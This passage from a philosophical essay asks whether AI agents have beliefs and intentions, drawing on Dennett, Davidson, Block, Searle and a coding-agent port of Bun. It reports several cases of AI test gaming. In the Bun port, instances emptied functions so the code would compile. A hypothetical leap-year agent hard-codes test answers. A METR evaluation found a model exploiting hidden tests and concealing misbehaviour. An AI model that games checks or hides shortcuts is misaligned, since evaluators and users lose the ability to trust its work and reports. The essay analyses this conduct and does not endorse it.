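| One running instance | It translated, reviewed or corrected part of the code. | It knew only part of the plan and stopped long before the port was finished. |
| The whole assembly of instances, loops, files and tests | It kept the work going and corrected many of its own mistakes. | It depended on Sumner when the loops themselves went wrong. |
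| Sumner and the assembly together | They chose the goal, carried it out and merged the result. | Sumner supervised the assembly and did not rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. |

The weights are the weakest candidate. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code wanted it accepted, while the Claude that reviewed it wanted to find problems. If this is literally true, the wants belong to the instances, because both had the same weights. If language-model agents can intend anything, an instance could intend to translate the file it was given, but its input gave it little reason to have a view on whether Bun should be in Rust.

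Like the charity whose trustees decide by vote, the assembly can follow a plan that none of its members holds in full. It also replaced code that failed its tests. But when instances discarded one another's work or emptied functions to make the code compile, Sumner, rather than the assembly, saw that this defeated the project's purpose and had the instructions changed. If an assembly noticed such failures and rewrote its own loops to prevent them, the case for calling the plan its own would be much stronger.

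## Whether being interpretable as an agent is enough

Sumner wrote that the Claude that wrote the code for Bun wanted that code accepted. Some philosophers think that such a statement is literally true if it explains and predicts the system's behaviour well enough. On this view, called interpretationism, to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to be a system whose behaviour makes sense when someone ascribes them to it. Interpretationism offers a direct case for machine agency because it does not require a living body or any particular pattern of activations.

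### Predicting by assuming rationality

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

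Someone who assumes that the Sokoban network wants the boxes on the targets can usually predict where the boxes will end up without knowing the network's weights. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the same strategy does not help predict what a pocket calculator will do, because a calculator does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state. For Dennett, whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

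Dennett held that the intentional stance reveals real patterns, so on his view beliefs do not exist only in the observer's mind. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he telephoned an order for shares. But if the Martians did not see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, they would have missed a real pattern.

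*AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts Davidson as an interpretationist too, although he also held that reasons cause actions. Davidson stressed that attitudes come in groups. Nobody can believe that a software test has failed without believing a good deal about software and tests. What an action reveals about someone's desires also depends on her beliefs. A woman carrying an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or want to return it and expect to meet its owner. An interpreter therefore has to fit many beliefs and desires to her behaviour at once, assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings.

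*AI Wellbeing* applies this approach to a language-model agent that organised a party in a simulated town. Unless the agent had the goal of holding the party, little would connect its many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape. The researchers had written the idea of a party into the agent's description, but for an interpretationist it does not matter where a goal came from.

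Interpretationism also allows anti-representationalists to hold that people have beliefs, and it is why Dennett could resist the eliminativist argument. Garfield, in *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, accepts that people have beliefs but denies that they have mental representations. He gives the example of sending his parents photographs of their grandchildren because the children cannot be there, whereas someone looking at the children does not need a picture. An anti-representationalist who combined this view with interpretationism could ascribe beliefs to a network whether or not anyone found representations in it.

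### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the claim that language models like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Their argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise, runs roughly as follows:

1. People can reliably tell from someone's behaviour that she is answering a question.
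2. The same everyday practice leads people to say, quite literally, that ChatGPT answers questions.
3. So people have good initial reason to believe that it does.
4. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, because without them it would not be a coherent action.
5. So people also have good reason to believe that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

Premise (4) relies on the kind of holism that Davidson defended. Cappelen and Dever refuse to start from a theory of mind or from the details of the computation. They use the term "Just an X" fallacy for dismissing a model's abilities by giving a low-level description of it.

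The everyday practice may be less reliable for machines than for people. Dung cites research in which superficial features, such as a machine's appearance, strongly affected whether people ascribed mental states to it. In a survey that Millière and Buckner mention, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, although most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories take human beings as their model, but adds that people's judgements about chatbots are also anthropomorphic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that even if people are wrong about whether a chatbot is conscious, which is hidden, they may still be right that it answers questions, which is easy to observe.

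Premise (4) is harder to defend. A railway website answers questions about the next train to Leeds, and nobody infers that it intends anything. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this undemanding sense, answering does not presuppose intentions. If it answers in a more demanding sense, people cannot know this from the text on the screen alone. Cappelen and Dever can point out that ChatGPT also explains its answers, corrects them and returns to earlier points, so ascribing attitudes to it explains far more than ascribing them to the website would.

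The argument also works in reverse. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing, because words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Holism links speech to intentions, but it does not settle whether to start from the models' apparent answers or from doubts about their intentions.

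### Explanation as evidence

List gives interpretability a smaller role than Dennett does. He treats it as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. List thinks that if people cannot explain a system's behaviour well without treating it as an agent, they have good evidence that it is one. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains so much.

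List's account of causal control helps to rule out the possibility that talk of beliefs and goals is only a convenience for people who lack the time or knowledge for a better explanation. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without the state, and would have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. When a voter raises his arm, his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference, but the exact state of his neurons does not, because he would have raised his arm even if a few of them had fired differently. For an AI system, one can ask whether its behaviour varies more systematically with its goals and representations than with low-level details of the computation. The answer may depend on experiments like those on the Sokoban network, which makes List's approach a less pure form of interpretationism.

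### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by searching a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. If people could type any of 1,000 sentences at each turn, the machine would need replies for 1,000 openings, a million sequences of two sentences, and 10³⁰ sequences of ten. Nobody could build such a machine, but Block's objection concerns what having a mind consists in, so the machine only has to be conceivable. In conversation it would be as interpretable as a person, yet all the intelligence in its replies would come from whoever wrote the table.

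An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, which few people will find credible, or add that a believer must not have a stored reply for every input. This is a requirement about inner structure, but a weak one, since it demands neither symbols nor a separate state for each belief. List can deal with the case more easily, because anyone who opened the machine and found the table would have a better explanation of its replies and no longer have evidence that it was an agent.

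Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and produce text that does not occur in their training data. This is a good defence of language models, but it appeals to how they produce their behaviour, so anyone who gives it has accepted that being interpretable as an agent is not enough.

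### Borrowed meaning and random draws

John Searle distinguished between original intentionality, which a thought has by itself, and derived intentionality, which words and instruments get from people. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies this distinction to language models. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 °C in a freezing room is only faulty, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that treating a language model as if it had beliefs may help predict its behavior but cannot make its states meaningful for the model itself.

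Dennett replied to Searle that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection gave brain states their functions. Training might similarly give functions to a language model's internal states. According to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, training on people's preferences selects internal states partly because they contribute to factually accurate answers, and this can give those states the function of representing the world. Keshet could object that having a function does not make anything meaningful to a system. He suggests that meaning requires contact with the world through perception, movement or experience, and that models which also process images and sound still rely mainly on text. This requirement would exclude chatbots, but perhaps not every robot that a learned network controls.

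Keshet also argues that the random draw programs usually use to pick each word is not a choice. Suppose that a coding agent's next word is "edit" with probability 0.7, "delete" with probability 0.2 and "keep" with probability 0.1. In about 20 of 100 runs, the agent will start to delete something, and only the draw distinguishes these runs from the others. Keshet concludes that this variation is randomness, not authorship.

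Keshet is right about the random draw, but a choice could still occur before it. If the user switches the randomness off, the program always takes the most probable word, and the agent always edits. The process that made "edit" more probable than "delete" might have involved comparing their consequences. Keshet replies that even models that write out several solutions and pick one are only selecting statistically. But he infers this largely from how such models are built and trained, which is the redescription fallacy again. His claim that sampling plays no part in training is true of next-word prediction, but in training by reward, models commonly sample their own answers and receive rewards for the good ones.

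His main conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires regarding one's actions as one's own and being answerable for them. A system could act or plan without meeting this requirement, as many animals presumably do.

### Characters and unstable answers

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot plays characters, and that one should not attribute the characters' attitudes to the model. They described a guessing game in which a model claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, whereas a person who had thought of an object would name the same one again.

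Shanahan's comparison of language models to actors is more useful as a warning against taking a model's words at face value than as an argument that there is nothing to interpret. An agent that deletes a folder while playing a careless programmer has really deleted it, whereas an actor who plays a murderer kills nobody. If the character lasts for the whole job and ascribing goals to it predicts what happens to the files, an interpretationist can treat the character as the agent. The comparison is also incomplete because an actor has intentions of her own, such as getting to the end of the play. If a model has attitudes behind its roles, then it has attitudes after all, and if it has none, nothing is playing the roles in the way an actor does.

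Role-play makes deception harder to study in practice, since a system without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a part, and that changing the context easily changes what they seem to believe. A model's false statement may therefore be a lie or just the continuation of a story.

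People's beliefs also change when they learn something new, so a change in a model's answers is more worrying when the model has received no new information. Suppose researchers put the same yes-or-no question to a model in 100 different wordings. If it answers "yes" to 95 of them, ascribing a belief helps to predict its answer to the next wording. If it answers "yes" to 55, the ascription predicts little better than a coin toss, and an interpretationist should say that the model has no settled belief. The result could differ by subject. List cites a 2023 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models' representations of places and times were robust to changes in the prompt. Keshet imagines a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them. Such a model might have a stable belief about where Paris is but none about whether people ought to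 keep their promises.

### Working code or passing tests

Rival accounts of what an agent believes and wants can fit the same behaviour but make different predictions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies four tests that require "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 1900 and 2023. The agent writes a function that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year. This function passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 2028, which is also a leap year.

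The agent may have intended only to pass the tests, or it may have intended to write working code but believed that no other years would ever come up. Either intention fits the function if we also ascribe suitable beliefs to the agent, as we would expect from Davidson's holism. To distinguish the two intentions, we have to change the circumstances.

| What the user changes | Prediction if the agent intends working code | Prediction if it intends passing tests |
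|---|---|---|
| Explains that the function must work for every year, but leaves the tests alone | It writes the general rule. | It keeps its function, which still passes. |
| Adds a mistaken test, according to which 2100 is a leap year | It leaves the test failing and reports the mistake. | It makes the function return "yes" for 2100. |
| Removes the tests and asks for the function again | It writes the general rule. | It has no reason to prefer the general rule to any other function. |
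| Announces hidden tests on other years | It writes the general rule. | It also writes the general rule. |

The last change does not help decide between the two ascriptions, though it might seem the most natural one to try. If the agent wrote the general rule after the user's explanation and also reported the mistaken test, the better ascription would be that it intended to write working code and had misunderstood the job. If it kept its function and then adapted it to the mistaken test, the other ascription would predict its behaviour better. Its behaviour might also vary so much with the wording of the request that neither ascription predicted it well. Dennett would then say there was no further fact about what the agent intended, while List could look for an internal state that made the difference.

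Real models take similar shortcuts. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task rules out. For example, in one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

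METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| How the runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
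| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour was the same. If runs where the model took a shortcut count as successes, the estimate measures how well it gets a passing result by any means. Counting them as failures gives an estimate closer to how well it solves the tasks in the permitted ways, but this may be too low, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut.

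We cannot tell from the figures alone what the model intended. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some of these runs may have involved something like a misunderstanding. But METR reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and it is hard to interpret an agent that hides a shortcut as believing that the user wanted it. METR does not say whether the concealment occurred in the runs behind these estimates.

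### A profile instead of a verdict

Dung proposes describing a system along five dimensions of agency instead of asking whether it is an agent. He uses Dennett's criterion only for minimal goal-directedness, which he thinks every agent must have. A system meets this criterion if ascribing goals to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. More demanding goal-directedness requires model-based choice. One can test for this by making an outcome worthless, as when the chest in the two-room game is emptied, and seeing whether the system immediately stops pursuing that outcome.

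The other dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, not aboutness. He holds that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether less demanding conditions would also be enough. The table applies the profile to the Sokoban network and to a coding agent trained with rewards for finishing whole jobs.

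| Dimension | Sokoban network | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states in many situations | Clear in the minimal sense. It has part of a model of the game, but does not seem to calculate the reward for each route. | Clear in the minimal sense during a job, but it may be uncertain which goal to ascribe, as in the leap-year case. |
| Autonomy: starting its own behaviour and relying on what it has learned | It moves without prompts once a level has begun and learned how to play, but its goal is fixed. | It needs someone to give it a job, then takes many steps by itself. |
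| Efficacy: affecting the world without someone's help | Low, since it affects only a simulated board. | Higher, since it changes files that people use, but often under supervision. |
| Planning: learned sensitivity to what actions lead to, and looking far ahead | Present, with some pushes predictable 50 steps in advance. | Present, and over longer jobs, although much of the plan may be in files. |
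| Intentionality: acting for reasons | Probably absent, since nothing suggests that it can reflect on its reasons. | Uncertain. It can write down and revise reasons, but they may not be what moved it. |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent scores higher than the network on efficacy and probably on planning. But if its goals changed with the wording of the request, it might score lower on goal-directedness, and then neither system would have more agency than the other. The profile makes such comparisons more precise, but it does not settle whether the coding agent intends anything, because someone who doubts that it does will also doubt its score for acting for reasons.

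Courts often have to decide cases before this dispute is settled. *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal proposal by Gervais and Nay, treats legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than as a report on someone's inner states. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a Virginia court enforced an agreement to sell a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested otherwise. Gervais and Nay propose that courts decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional by considering how much initiative it shows, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where people use it. They say these factors do not establish that the system really has intentions. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. Either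 way, responsibility would remain with the people and companies that developed, deployed or used the system.
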